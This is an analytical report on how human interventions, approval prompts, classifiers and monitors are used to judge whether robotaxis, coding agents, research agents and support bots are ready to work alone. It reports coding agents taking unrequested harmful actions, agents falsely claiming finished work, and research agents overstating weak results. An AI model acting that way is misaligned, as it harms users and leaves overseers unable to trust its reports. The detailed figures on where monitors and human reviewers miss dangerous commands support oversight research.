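Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures of about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and more than 4 million miles and 400,000 rides a week. Outsiders can use these figures to calculate the most help the agents could give.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 42.3 million seconds of agent time a week. Over 4 million miles, that is at most 10.6 seconds of help per mile, or 106 seconds per ride. If each session took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, there would be one session every 2.8 miles.

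Nobody works without a pause, and the 70 include the team that deals with collisions and the police, so the true rate must be lower. How much lower depends on two numbers that Waymo hasn't published:

| Share of time agents spend helping cars | Help per mile | Miles per session, at 10 seconds each | Miles per session, at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.6 seconds | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 3.2 seconds | 3.1 | 9.4 |
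| 5% | 0.5 seconds | 19 | 57 |

The published staffing is consistent with every rate in the table, and the highest rate is 60 times the lowest. The calculation also limits only the time that agents spend. A request that the car resolves before anyone looks takes no agent time, so there could be far more requests than answered sessions.

Human Progress (2026), a website that collects evidence of improving living standards, treats the ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars as proof that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input. This is partly right. At an average of 12 mph, 4 million miles a week would keep about 2,000 cars moving at any moment, so 70 agents could be helping for at most 3.5% of the driving time.

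But that maximum falls within the 2 to 4% that Vogt gave for Cruise. So the staffing figures show that Waymo's fleet isn't driven by remote control, but not that its cars need less help than Cruise's did in 2023. Waymo could also lower its ratio of agents to cars by making passengers wait longer for an answer. Only a count of requests and answers would determine how much help the cars need.

### The federal response

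On 31 March 2026, Markey published his findings and asked NHTSA to investigate. His office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill on remote operators, including "robust reporting requirements", but he doesn't appear to have done so by early October. His AV Safety Data Act, which his office (2026) announced in January, would make companies report miles, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Those reports would help outsiders count stuck cars, but would not by themselves show how often a remote agent had kept a car from getting stuck.

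Others in Congress were more concerned about where the agents work. At a Senate hearing on 4 February, Waymo's safety chief disclosed that some are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Twelve days later, the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the Transportation Department to investigate foreign-based operators. An agent's location may affect delay and security, but it does not affect how often the cars need help.

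NHTSA's own steps have been modest. In June it withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating self-driving vehicles and increasing transparency about them, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In July it opened a public docket for new guidance on subjects including remote assistance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Neither requires companies to publish intervention rates, because a docket only collects comments and guidance doesn't bind companies the way a regulation does.

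The July package also gave Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi that doesn't meet some federal vehicle standards. The exemption lets NHTSA issue and update authorisations for Zoox's operations as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The agency might be able to use this power to ask Zoox how often its cars need help, but that would cover only one company. A national requirement would probably need an act of Congress, and federal standards for self-driving vehicles are unlikely to pass in the current session, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

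## Approval prompts and interruptions in a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A user describes a change to a program, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer until it finishes or needs something from the user. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how often people step in while the agent works, and a test of how often people catch a dangerous command. California's disengagement reports never included a comparable test of drivers.

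### How people supervise Claude Code

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to *Permission modes* in Anthropic's product documentation. Each approval prompt is a handover of one decision to the user, triggered by a rule, and the user intervenes only by refusing.

The user can also interrupt the agent while it works, for example if it is rewriting the wrong file. The agent can stop to ask a question, which is a handover that the agent initiates. In plan mode, the agent studies the problem and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the program until the user approves it. The user can also send the plan back with changes.

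Automatic approval removes some or all of the prompts. Users can allow all edits in the project folder, switch off almost every check, or write rules that always allow certain commands. In *auto mode*, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

Here is an invented session in Manual mode:

| Event | Number | Handover? | Intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt, accepted | 39 | Yes | No |
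| Approval prompt, refused | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Interruption by the user | 2 | No | Yes |
| Question from the agent | 3 | Yes | No |
| Plan sent back | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic could describe this session as having 46 contacts with a human or four interventions. If the user had turned on full automatic approval, 40 of the 46 contacts and one of the four interventions would have disappeared, even if the agent had proposed the same actions.

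### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how supervision changes as people get used to the product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn here is the stretch from when the agent starts working until it stops.

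The two trends conflict as signs of readiness, because the first suggests that people find the agent needs less supervision as they get to know it, while the second suggests that it needs more.

Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise the agent. A new user sees each command before it runs and can refuse a bad one, which leaves little to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when it goes wrong. Suppose that in 100 turns the agent tries to do ten things its user doesn't want, and the user always notices. A new user might refuse five at the prompt and interrupt the other five, while an experienced user might refuse one and interrupt nine. Refusals would be 80% lower and interruptions 80% higher for the experienced user, even though the agent is no better or worse.

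Anyone who reports a single "intervention rate" for a coding agent therefore has to say which events it includes. Counting only refusals would make the agent look better as its users gain experience, while counting only interruptions would make it look worse. Adding the two would help in this example only because every unwanted action gets exactly one refusal or interruption.

It also matters whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June study of about 400,000 sessions, a novice's instruction typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. If those figures also held for new and experienced users, interruptions in 5% and 9% of turns would mean one per 100 actions for new users and one per 133 for experienced ones. The rate per turn would then rise with experience while the rate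 per action fell. This comparison is rough because the June study rated people's expertise at the task, not their time with the product.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). But in about 19%, people had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Claude assigned these reasons, so they are approximate. Other companies may not be able to separate these reasons at all. Jellyfish, which measures software teams' work, says in *AI Agent Autonomy* that it can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding context in its Claude Code data.

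*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey, asked 203 developers why they step in. Of these, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A high interruption rate may therefore mean that the agent often builds the wrong thing, which makes it less useful but is weak evidence of how much harm it would do unsupervised.

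Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. This is reasonable for mistakes that develop over several minutes, but an interruption comes after the agent has started acting and can't bring back a deleted database. Of about a million actions Anthropic sampled from other companies' software built on its models, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Approval prompts are most valuable before these actions, and interruptions are a poor replacement for them.

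### The agent's own questions

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks it also stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and in 11% of stops it asks for confirmation before acting.

Counting these questions against the agent would reward it for guessing, just as penalising robotaxis for requesting remote help would. Anthropic says that recognising uncertainty and asking about it is an important safety property, but acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

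The product's settings also affect how many questions the agent asks. Anthropic says auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to clarify, so a user who switches to it gets fewer approval prompts and probably fewer questions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Someone who used that interval to measure readiness would see a ninefold improvement after a change of settings.

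### The best evidence for counting interventions

The best support for using intervention counts comes from Anthropic's internal data. Between August and December 2025, its staff's interventions fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Staff who had stopped paying attention would also have intervened less, but that would not have raised the success rate. The two results together are therefore much better evidence that the agent improved than the fall in interventions alone.

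The weak point is Anthropic's measure of success. Claude sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged whether each had succeeded. A model working from a session's record may count unfinished work as a success because the agent claimed to have finished. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often encountered agents that claimed completion when parts were missing or broken.

The measured success rate may also depend on how attentive the user is. A user's complaint gives the model grading the session evidence of failure, which is missing if the user doesn't notice that the work is wrong. Less attentive users could therefore produce both fewer interventions and a higher measured success rate.

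Anthropic's June study used a stricter measure, "verified success", for which the model had to classify the session as successful and find at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices' sessions reached at least partial success 77% of the time but verified success only 15% of the time. For users rated intermediate or better, the figures were 91 to 92% and 28 to 33%.

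The case for using the intervention count to measure readiness would be stronger if the verified success rate had doubled between August and December while interventions fell. It would be stronger still if engineers who didn't know the date of each session had checked a sample of the finished work. The number of interventions per session also depends on session length, so a rate per action or per hour would help to rule out shorter sessions as the explanation for the drop.

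### What people do with approval prompts

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on most of its plans a week later. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by reporting that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a figure of 93% and attributes it to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

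A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued. If 97% of the commands are harmless and useful, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything it proposes.

Even so, reviewing a plan is different from reviewing a command. In the June study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. They may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but they are less likely to care which command the agent uses to list files. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects how much people want to decide, rather than how carefully they read.

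Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, explains that prompts show the command but not what it will do to the files. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information, with some cases in both groups. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) attributed approving requests without much thought to being in a rush to finish.

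Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with its approval prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the remaining prompts. The data are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent all developers, but they don't come from a company with a product to defend.

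The 97% also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were very broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Claude Code's refusal rate would fall if users wrote rules for commands they would otherwise have refused, and nobody could tell from the 3% figure alone that this had happened.

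### A planted dangerous command

To find out how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

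Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. That share is a direct estimate of the detection rate (d in the model R = n × d + p), with a sampling error of about two percentage points. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposed this kind of measurement.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, if an agent proposed 1,000 dangerous commands in each period, the user would refuse 170 in the first and 50 in the second, and approvals would rise from 830 to 950. A manager who saw only the refusals might conclude that the agent had become more than three times safer, although it was exactly as dangerous as before.

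The total number of refusals would fall by 70% only if refusals of harmless commands fell by the same proportion. Part of the decline may also come from differences between testers, because each tester saw only one planted command. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. To separate fatigue from this effect, the vendor would have to randomize when each tester saw the command and compare testers who worked at similar speeds.

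It also isn't clear whether the 13.6% applies to people's own work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage, so they might have been more careful with a real database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Developers probably catch fewer of the mistakes that look like ordinary work.

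A smaller experiment gives some support for that last point. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, often while highly confident. Asking supervisors how carefully they checked is therefore a poor way to estimate d.

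### Handing approval to an automated check

Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the classifier allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
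| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A person approving every command would have added very little to the classifier. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. People refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they did worst where a second check would have been most useful. They might do better if they saw fewer prompts. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

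The result is a good reason to replace habitual clicking with the classifier, but it isn't evidence that the agent is ready to work without any check. Suppose a company's agents propose a million commands a week and 100 of them are dangerous. At the rates in the study, human approval would stop about 14 of the dangerous commands. The classifier would stop 89, leaving 11 a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the commands do and on how often the agent really proposes them, which the planted test can't measure.

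Willison (2026), a blogger and programmer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier is better than constant human approval, but points out that 11% of the commands still get through and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic's earlier test on real cases was slightly less favourable. The classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

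In that earlier post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it compares the classifier with testers who mostly approved dangerous commands. A team with two attentive engineers and few prompts might do much better than 13.6%, but it would have to test those engineers to find out.

Independent results also vary with the choice of test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that, with the built-in check, harm still occurred in 14.8% of tasks on one test set, compared with 19.7% without any approval. On another set, the figure with the check was 62.7%. Reports of the 89% figure should therefore name the test, just as reports of a disengagement rate should say which roads the cars drove on.

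### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

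This measures harm more directly than a count of refusals does, and the direction of the difference matches what we would expect from the planted test. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto-mode ones, there would be 63 sessions with serious unrequested harm under manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would then lead to harm more often, even though its percentage is lower. These flagging rates are invented, but the real ones are needed to calculate how often either mode leads to harm.

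Users also chose which mode to use. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work where a mistake does serious damage. Manual approval could then have a higher rate of harm even if it were safer for any given task.

A fair comparison would assign the two modes at random to similar work, count all sessions, and have people grade a sample without knowing which mode was used. Such an experiment would be hard to justify on a live database, but a company could run one on copies of its systems.

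Anthropic had a commercial reason to present auto mode favourably, since fewer prompts make the product more convenient and let the agent do more work. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its February study, it argued that regulators shouldn't require a human to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later test supports that argument for prompts that people don't read. A rule that also required testing whether approvers caught planted errors would be much harder to satisfy by clicking "yes".

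### What a planted test adds to a reported rate

A planted test measures the detection rate only for the kind of error it plants. Users refuse 3% of Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. If every refusal were of a dangerous command, and users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, then 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous, which is hardly believable. Most refusals must have another reason, such as the user finding a command unnecessary. Dividing the total refusal rate by 13.6% would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger, so the reviewer would first have to sort the refusals by type and divide only the rate of dangerous-command refusals by 13.6%.

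The test should also include harmless prompts that look like the dangerous ones. *Shall We Approve?* does this for automated checks by pairing each dangerous task with a safe twin. A supervisor who refuses both is cautious but hasn't shown that they can tell them apart. The share of safe twins refused can be used to estimate precautionary interventions, which a test with only dangerous commands can't measure.

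Anyone who publishes an intervention rate with a planted test should report when in the session the planted items appeared, since 17% and 5% would lead to very different estimates of what the supervisor missed. They should also repeat the test after a change in staffing, software or the number of prompts. With 100 planted commands instead of 1,053, the margin of error around 13.6% would be nearly seven percentage points either way. A small team might need months to get a useful estimate, because supervisors would start to expect planted commands if there were too many.

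## How much help AI laboratories' research agents need

OpenAI and Anthropic both use coding agents to develop their next models. In September 2026 each company published figures on how much of that work its agents can do. If agents could do all of it, an AI system could build its own successor without human help, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Most public information about how close the laboratories are to that point comes from the laboratories themselves.

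### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, on the deadline it had set a year earlier. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This definition doesn't specify how often the intern has to succeed or how much help it can have. An agent that finishes one in five three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every hour, could arguably meet the definition. The figures OpenAI published with the announcement are more useful.

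OpenAI had an AI agent classify the tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents. The classifying agent sorted the tasks by how long a human would probably need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI doesn't define "intervention" in the post. A researcher might answer the agent's question or point out that it has spent three hours training the wrong model. If answers count, "over half" may describe agents that mostly need a few details, but if only corrections count, the agents went wrong in most of the long tasks they eventually completed. Counting tasks with "one or more" interventions also treats a task with a single remark the same as a task with twenty corrections.

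Leaving out uncertain outcomes is sensible, since nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing what succeeded. But the remaining tasks probably need less judgement than the excluded ones, because it's much easier to tell whether an agent has fixed a crashing program than whether it has picked the right experiment to run next.

### Success with help and success without it

Suppose researchers give their agents 100 tasks of 4–8 hours, with these invented results:

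| | Researcher stepped in | Researcher didn't step in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Agent failed | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The total of 60 supports the claim that researchers with agents get most of these tasks done, but not that agents would do so alone. Without help, the 25 tasks that succeeded unaided would still have succeeded, but some of the 35 aided successes would have failed. The unsupervised success rate is therefore between 25% and 60%, assuming that help never turned a success into a failure. To narrow that range, OpenAI would have to rerun a sample of the aided tasks with nobody helping.

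OpenAI's real finding sets a similar limit. Even if its agents had succeeded at every 4–8 hour task, they would have done fewer than half without an intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, so the agents might do better alone than this suggests. Still, this record is poor support for the claim that they are ready to work unsupervised on a task that takes a person a day.

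OpenAI says that its automated research intern works "under human direction" and that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Human interns need plenty of correction too, but readers may take "automated" to mean "without people". OpenAI's definition of the intern also covers tasks that take a few days. The company reports that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the intern probably needs even more help with these longer tasks.

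The overall intervention rate could stay flat even as the agents improve, because OpenAI's researchers are giving them longer and more ambitious tasks. Similarly, experienced Claude Code users interrupted their agent more often, though the agent had not got worse. OpenAI's breakdown by task length partly corrects for the change in tasks.

Some of OpenAI's other figures are weak evidence of how much help its agents need. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to that total. The decline in researchers' questions to colleagues is better evidence. Researchers now post less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical support, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. People presumably go where they get useful answers, so the agents have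 probably become good at troubleshooting. Troubleshooting is only a small part of research, though, and high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic reported on 17 September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which it presented in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale of automation levels (AL) that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the meaning of the top levels and enough of the results to work out the rest:

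| Level | What the AI does | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works with no human in the loop | 0% |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less, or nothing | Under 10% |

Anthropic's announcement was true, but from the same ratings it could also have truthfully announced that Claude does none of the company's research autonomously, or that Claude collaborates on or leads over 90% of it.

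The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is hard to draw. Suppose a researcher asks Claude whether a change in the training data makes a model better at arithmetic. Claude writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the report, but the researcher steps in twice to make it use a fairer comparison. One rater might call this supervision of a task that Claude led, and another might call it close direction. The descriptions of the two levels give no threshold for the number of interventions.

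So much of the work is rated AL3 that small differences in judgement there would change the headline figure considerably. The figure would be about 42% if a more generous rater moved a quarter of the AL3 work up a level, and about 20% if a stricter rater moved a quarter of the AL4 work down a level.

A boundary can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose there are ten equally important kinds of work, and Claude "leads" one when it does at least 75% of the steps without direction. If it did 70% of the steps in all ten in February, and by August did 76% in three and still 70% in the other seven, the share it leads would jump from zero to 30%. The average share of steps it did without direction would rise by less than two percentage points. Claude's real improvement may have been much larger, but the rise from under 1% to 26% can't show how large.

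Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model that reads a session's record may give Claude credit for a decision that the researcher had already made in a meeting. If the company used a newer model to rate the August work than the February work, part of the rise could come from the change of rater. Anthropic could check for both problems by asking researchers to rate a sample from each month without telling them the date.

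Anthropic also published a count of how often an automated monitor stopped its agents. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August, and the monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor made more than a billion decisions and blocked the action in one of every 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. This count is as ambiguous as a count of human interventions, because the monitor may miss harmful actions.

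People see very little of this work, so human supervision can't mean that somebody reads every step. According to Raj, Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and pass about 50 of the most urgent cases to humans. If one in 200 of the other flagged transcripts contained something serious, people would miss about 500 serious cases a week.

### Two papers without human help

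An agent can also work without any help and produce something that nobody wants. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

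The agents did all of the engineering without human help, so they would score perfectly on a count of interventions. The original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the failures were errors of judgement. The agents proposed research directions close to the original authors', but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and didn't fundamentally change course afterwards. They finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, even though the papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

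A supervisor who spoke up on the first day might have prevented some of this, but the agents did get criticism. They had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections that human reviewers raised later. The agents' self-review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

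The number of interventions can't replace an assessment of the finished work. An agent that produces a publishable paper after ten interventions is more useful than one that produces an unusable paper with none. To show that its agents can do research alone, a laboratory would need good results from tasks on which the agents had little help.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results suggested that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. But both reviewers of these two papers confidently gave very low scores, and a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly every failure. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built stronger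 models, which might do better.

The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI's intern does well-defined tasks and these questions were open-ended. Together, the result and the claim suggest that agents can do much of the engineering if people choose the questions and decide when an answer is good enough.

Kirgis and colleagues also explain that acceptance by a conference would be weak evidence of automation, because a developer can submit many AI-written papers cheaply and announce only the successes. The AI Scientist-v2 team submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A major language-research conference accepted a paper from another system, Zochi, but people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees. Anyone who cites an accepted paper as proof of automation should state how many papers were submitted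 and what work people did on each.

### Reasons to report a high figure or a low one

A laboratory has a reason to report that its agents need little help, because investors may pay more for a company whose product speeds up its own improvement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever. OpenAI had also promised to deliver its research intern by a fixed date.

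Reporting a high figure can also create problems for a company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. A company that reports crossing such a threshold may have to add safeguards or slow down, so it has a reason to describe its agents only as assistants in a safety report, even if it calls them leaders elsewhere.

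In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's February safety report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. KSL reports that METR later judged that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" how much AI speeds up research.

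These findings don't prove that Anthropic deliberately slanted its reports. It published the 26% figure only weeks after the August report, and by then its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down, so the company's interests were mixed.

### METR's check on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's account. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than how much of the research Claude leads, so the assessment can't confirm the 26% figure.

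The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI but warned that this share was very uncertain.

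Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions did not drive progress. If that's right, a laboratory can roughly double its pace while people remain involved in nearly everything. A high intervention rate would then show that the agents weren't ready to work alone, but it wouldn't rule out fast progress.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is compatible with a twofold speed-up if AI made about 55% of the research process 12 times faster and the other 45% took as long as before. But the estimates may be wrong, since METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers.

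According to Infobae, METR warned that the index behind the twofold figure covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, still thought that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

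Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands relative to its safety policy.

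McCandlish's argument is reasonable for research methods but much weaker for the automation index. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor measures like this one from inside the company. They could re-rate a few hundred tasks, count the interventions in each, and publish how often they agreed with Anthropic's models about which tasks Claude led. A competitor would learn almost nothing from that agreement rate about how to train a better model.

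## Customer-service agents and transfers to a human

When an AI agent answers a company's customers, the customer is often the only person following the conversation. Unlike a researcher supervising a research agent, who can usually recognise bad work, the customer may not know the right answer and can leave without telling anyone. Companies nevertheless judge these agents largely by how many conversations end without an employee getting involved.

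### Scoring 100 chats

The *transfer rate* is the share of contacts that the agent passes to a human, and the *containment rate* is the share that end without a transfer. *Deflection* means roughly the same as containment. The *resolution rate* should be the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved. Vendors rarely know whether it was, so they infer it from what the customer does next.

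Suppose a shop's agent has 100 chats. It solves 60 problems and transfers 20 customers to a human. Another 15 give up in frustration: nine leave silently after a useless answer, four write that it didn't help and then leave, and two leave before getting any answer. The last five get a wrong answer and believe it. In total, 26 customers say thanks, including two of those with a wrong answer.

Fin, a customer-service agent from the company formerly called Intercom, has public definitions for most of these measures. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* counts a chat as resolved if the customer says something like "that helped", or leaves after an answer without complaining or asking for a person. The shop could report any of these figures:

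| Measure | Chats that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | All except transfers | 80% |
| Deflection, as Fin defines it | The same 80 here | 80% |
| Resolution, as Fin defines it | 60 solved, 5 wrong, 9 silent departures | 74% |
| True resolution | 60 solved | 60% |
| Confirmed resolution | 26 who said thanks | 26% |
| Transfer | 20 transferred | 20% |

The resolution rate can even exceed the containment rate, because Fin leaves out chats its agent had no chance to resolve, such as those in which the customer asked for a person before asking a question. If ten of the 20 transfers were like that, the resolution rate would be 74 out of 90, or 82%. Fin also offers an "automation rate", which divides by all conversations and would be 74% here.

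If all 20 transfers were necessary, 40 of the 100 customers needed a person and 20 of them got one. This gives a detection rate (d) of 0.5 in the earlier model, R = n × d + p. Most of the other 20 customers noticed the problem, but an unhappy customer, unlike a test driver, can leave.

### Paying per resolution

Vendors increasingly charge for results. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent* lists a price of $0.99 per outcome, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month. Most outcomes are resolutions. Under Fin's billing terms, 24 hours of silence after an answer counts as an "assumed resolution", even if the customer left because the answer was frustrating. The buyer pays nothing if the agent detects the frustration and transfers the customer, or if the customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a stricter rule,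 under which Fin charges only when the customer confirms the resolution.

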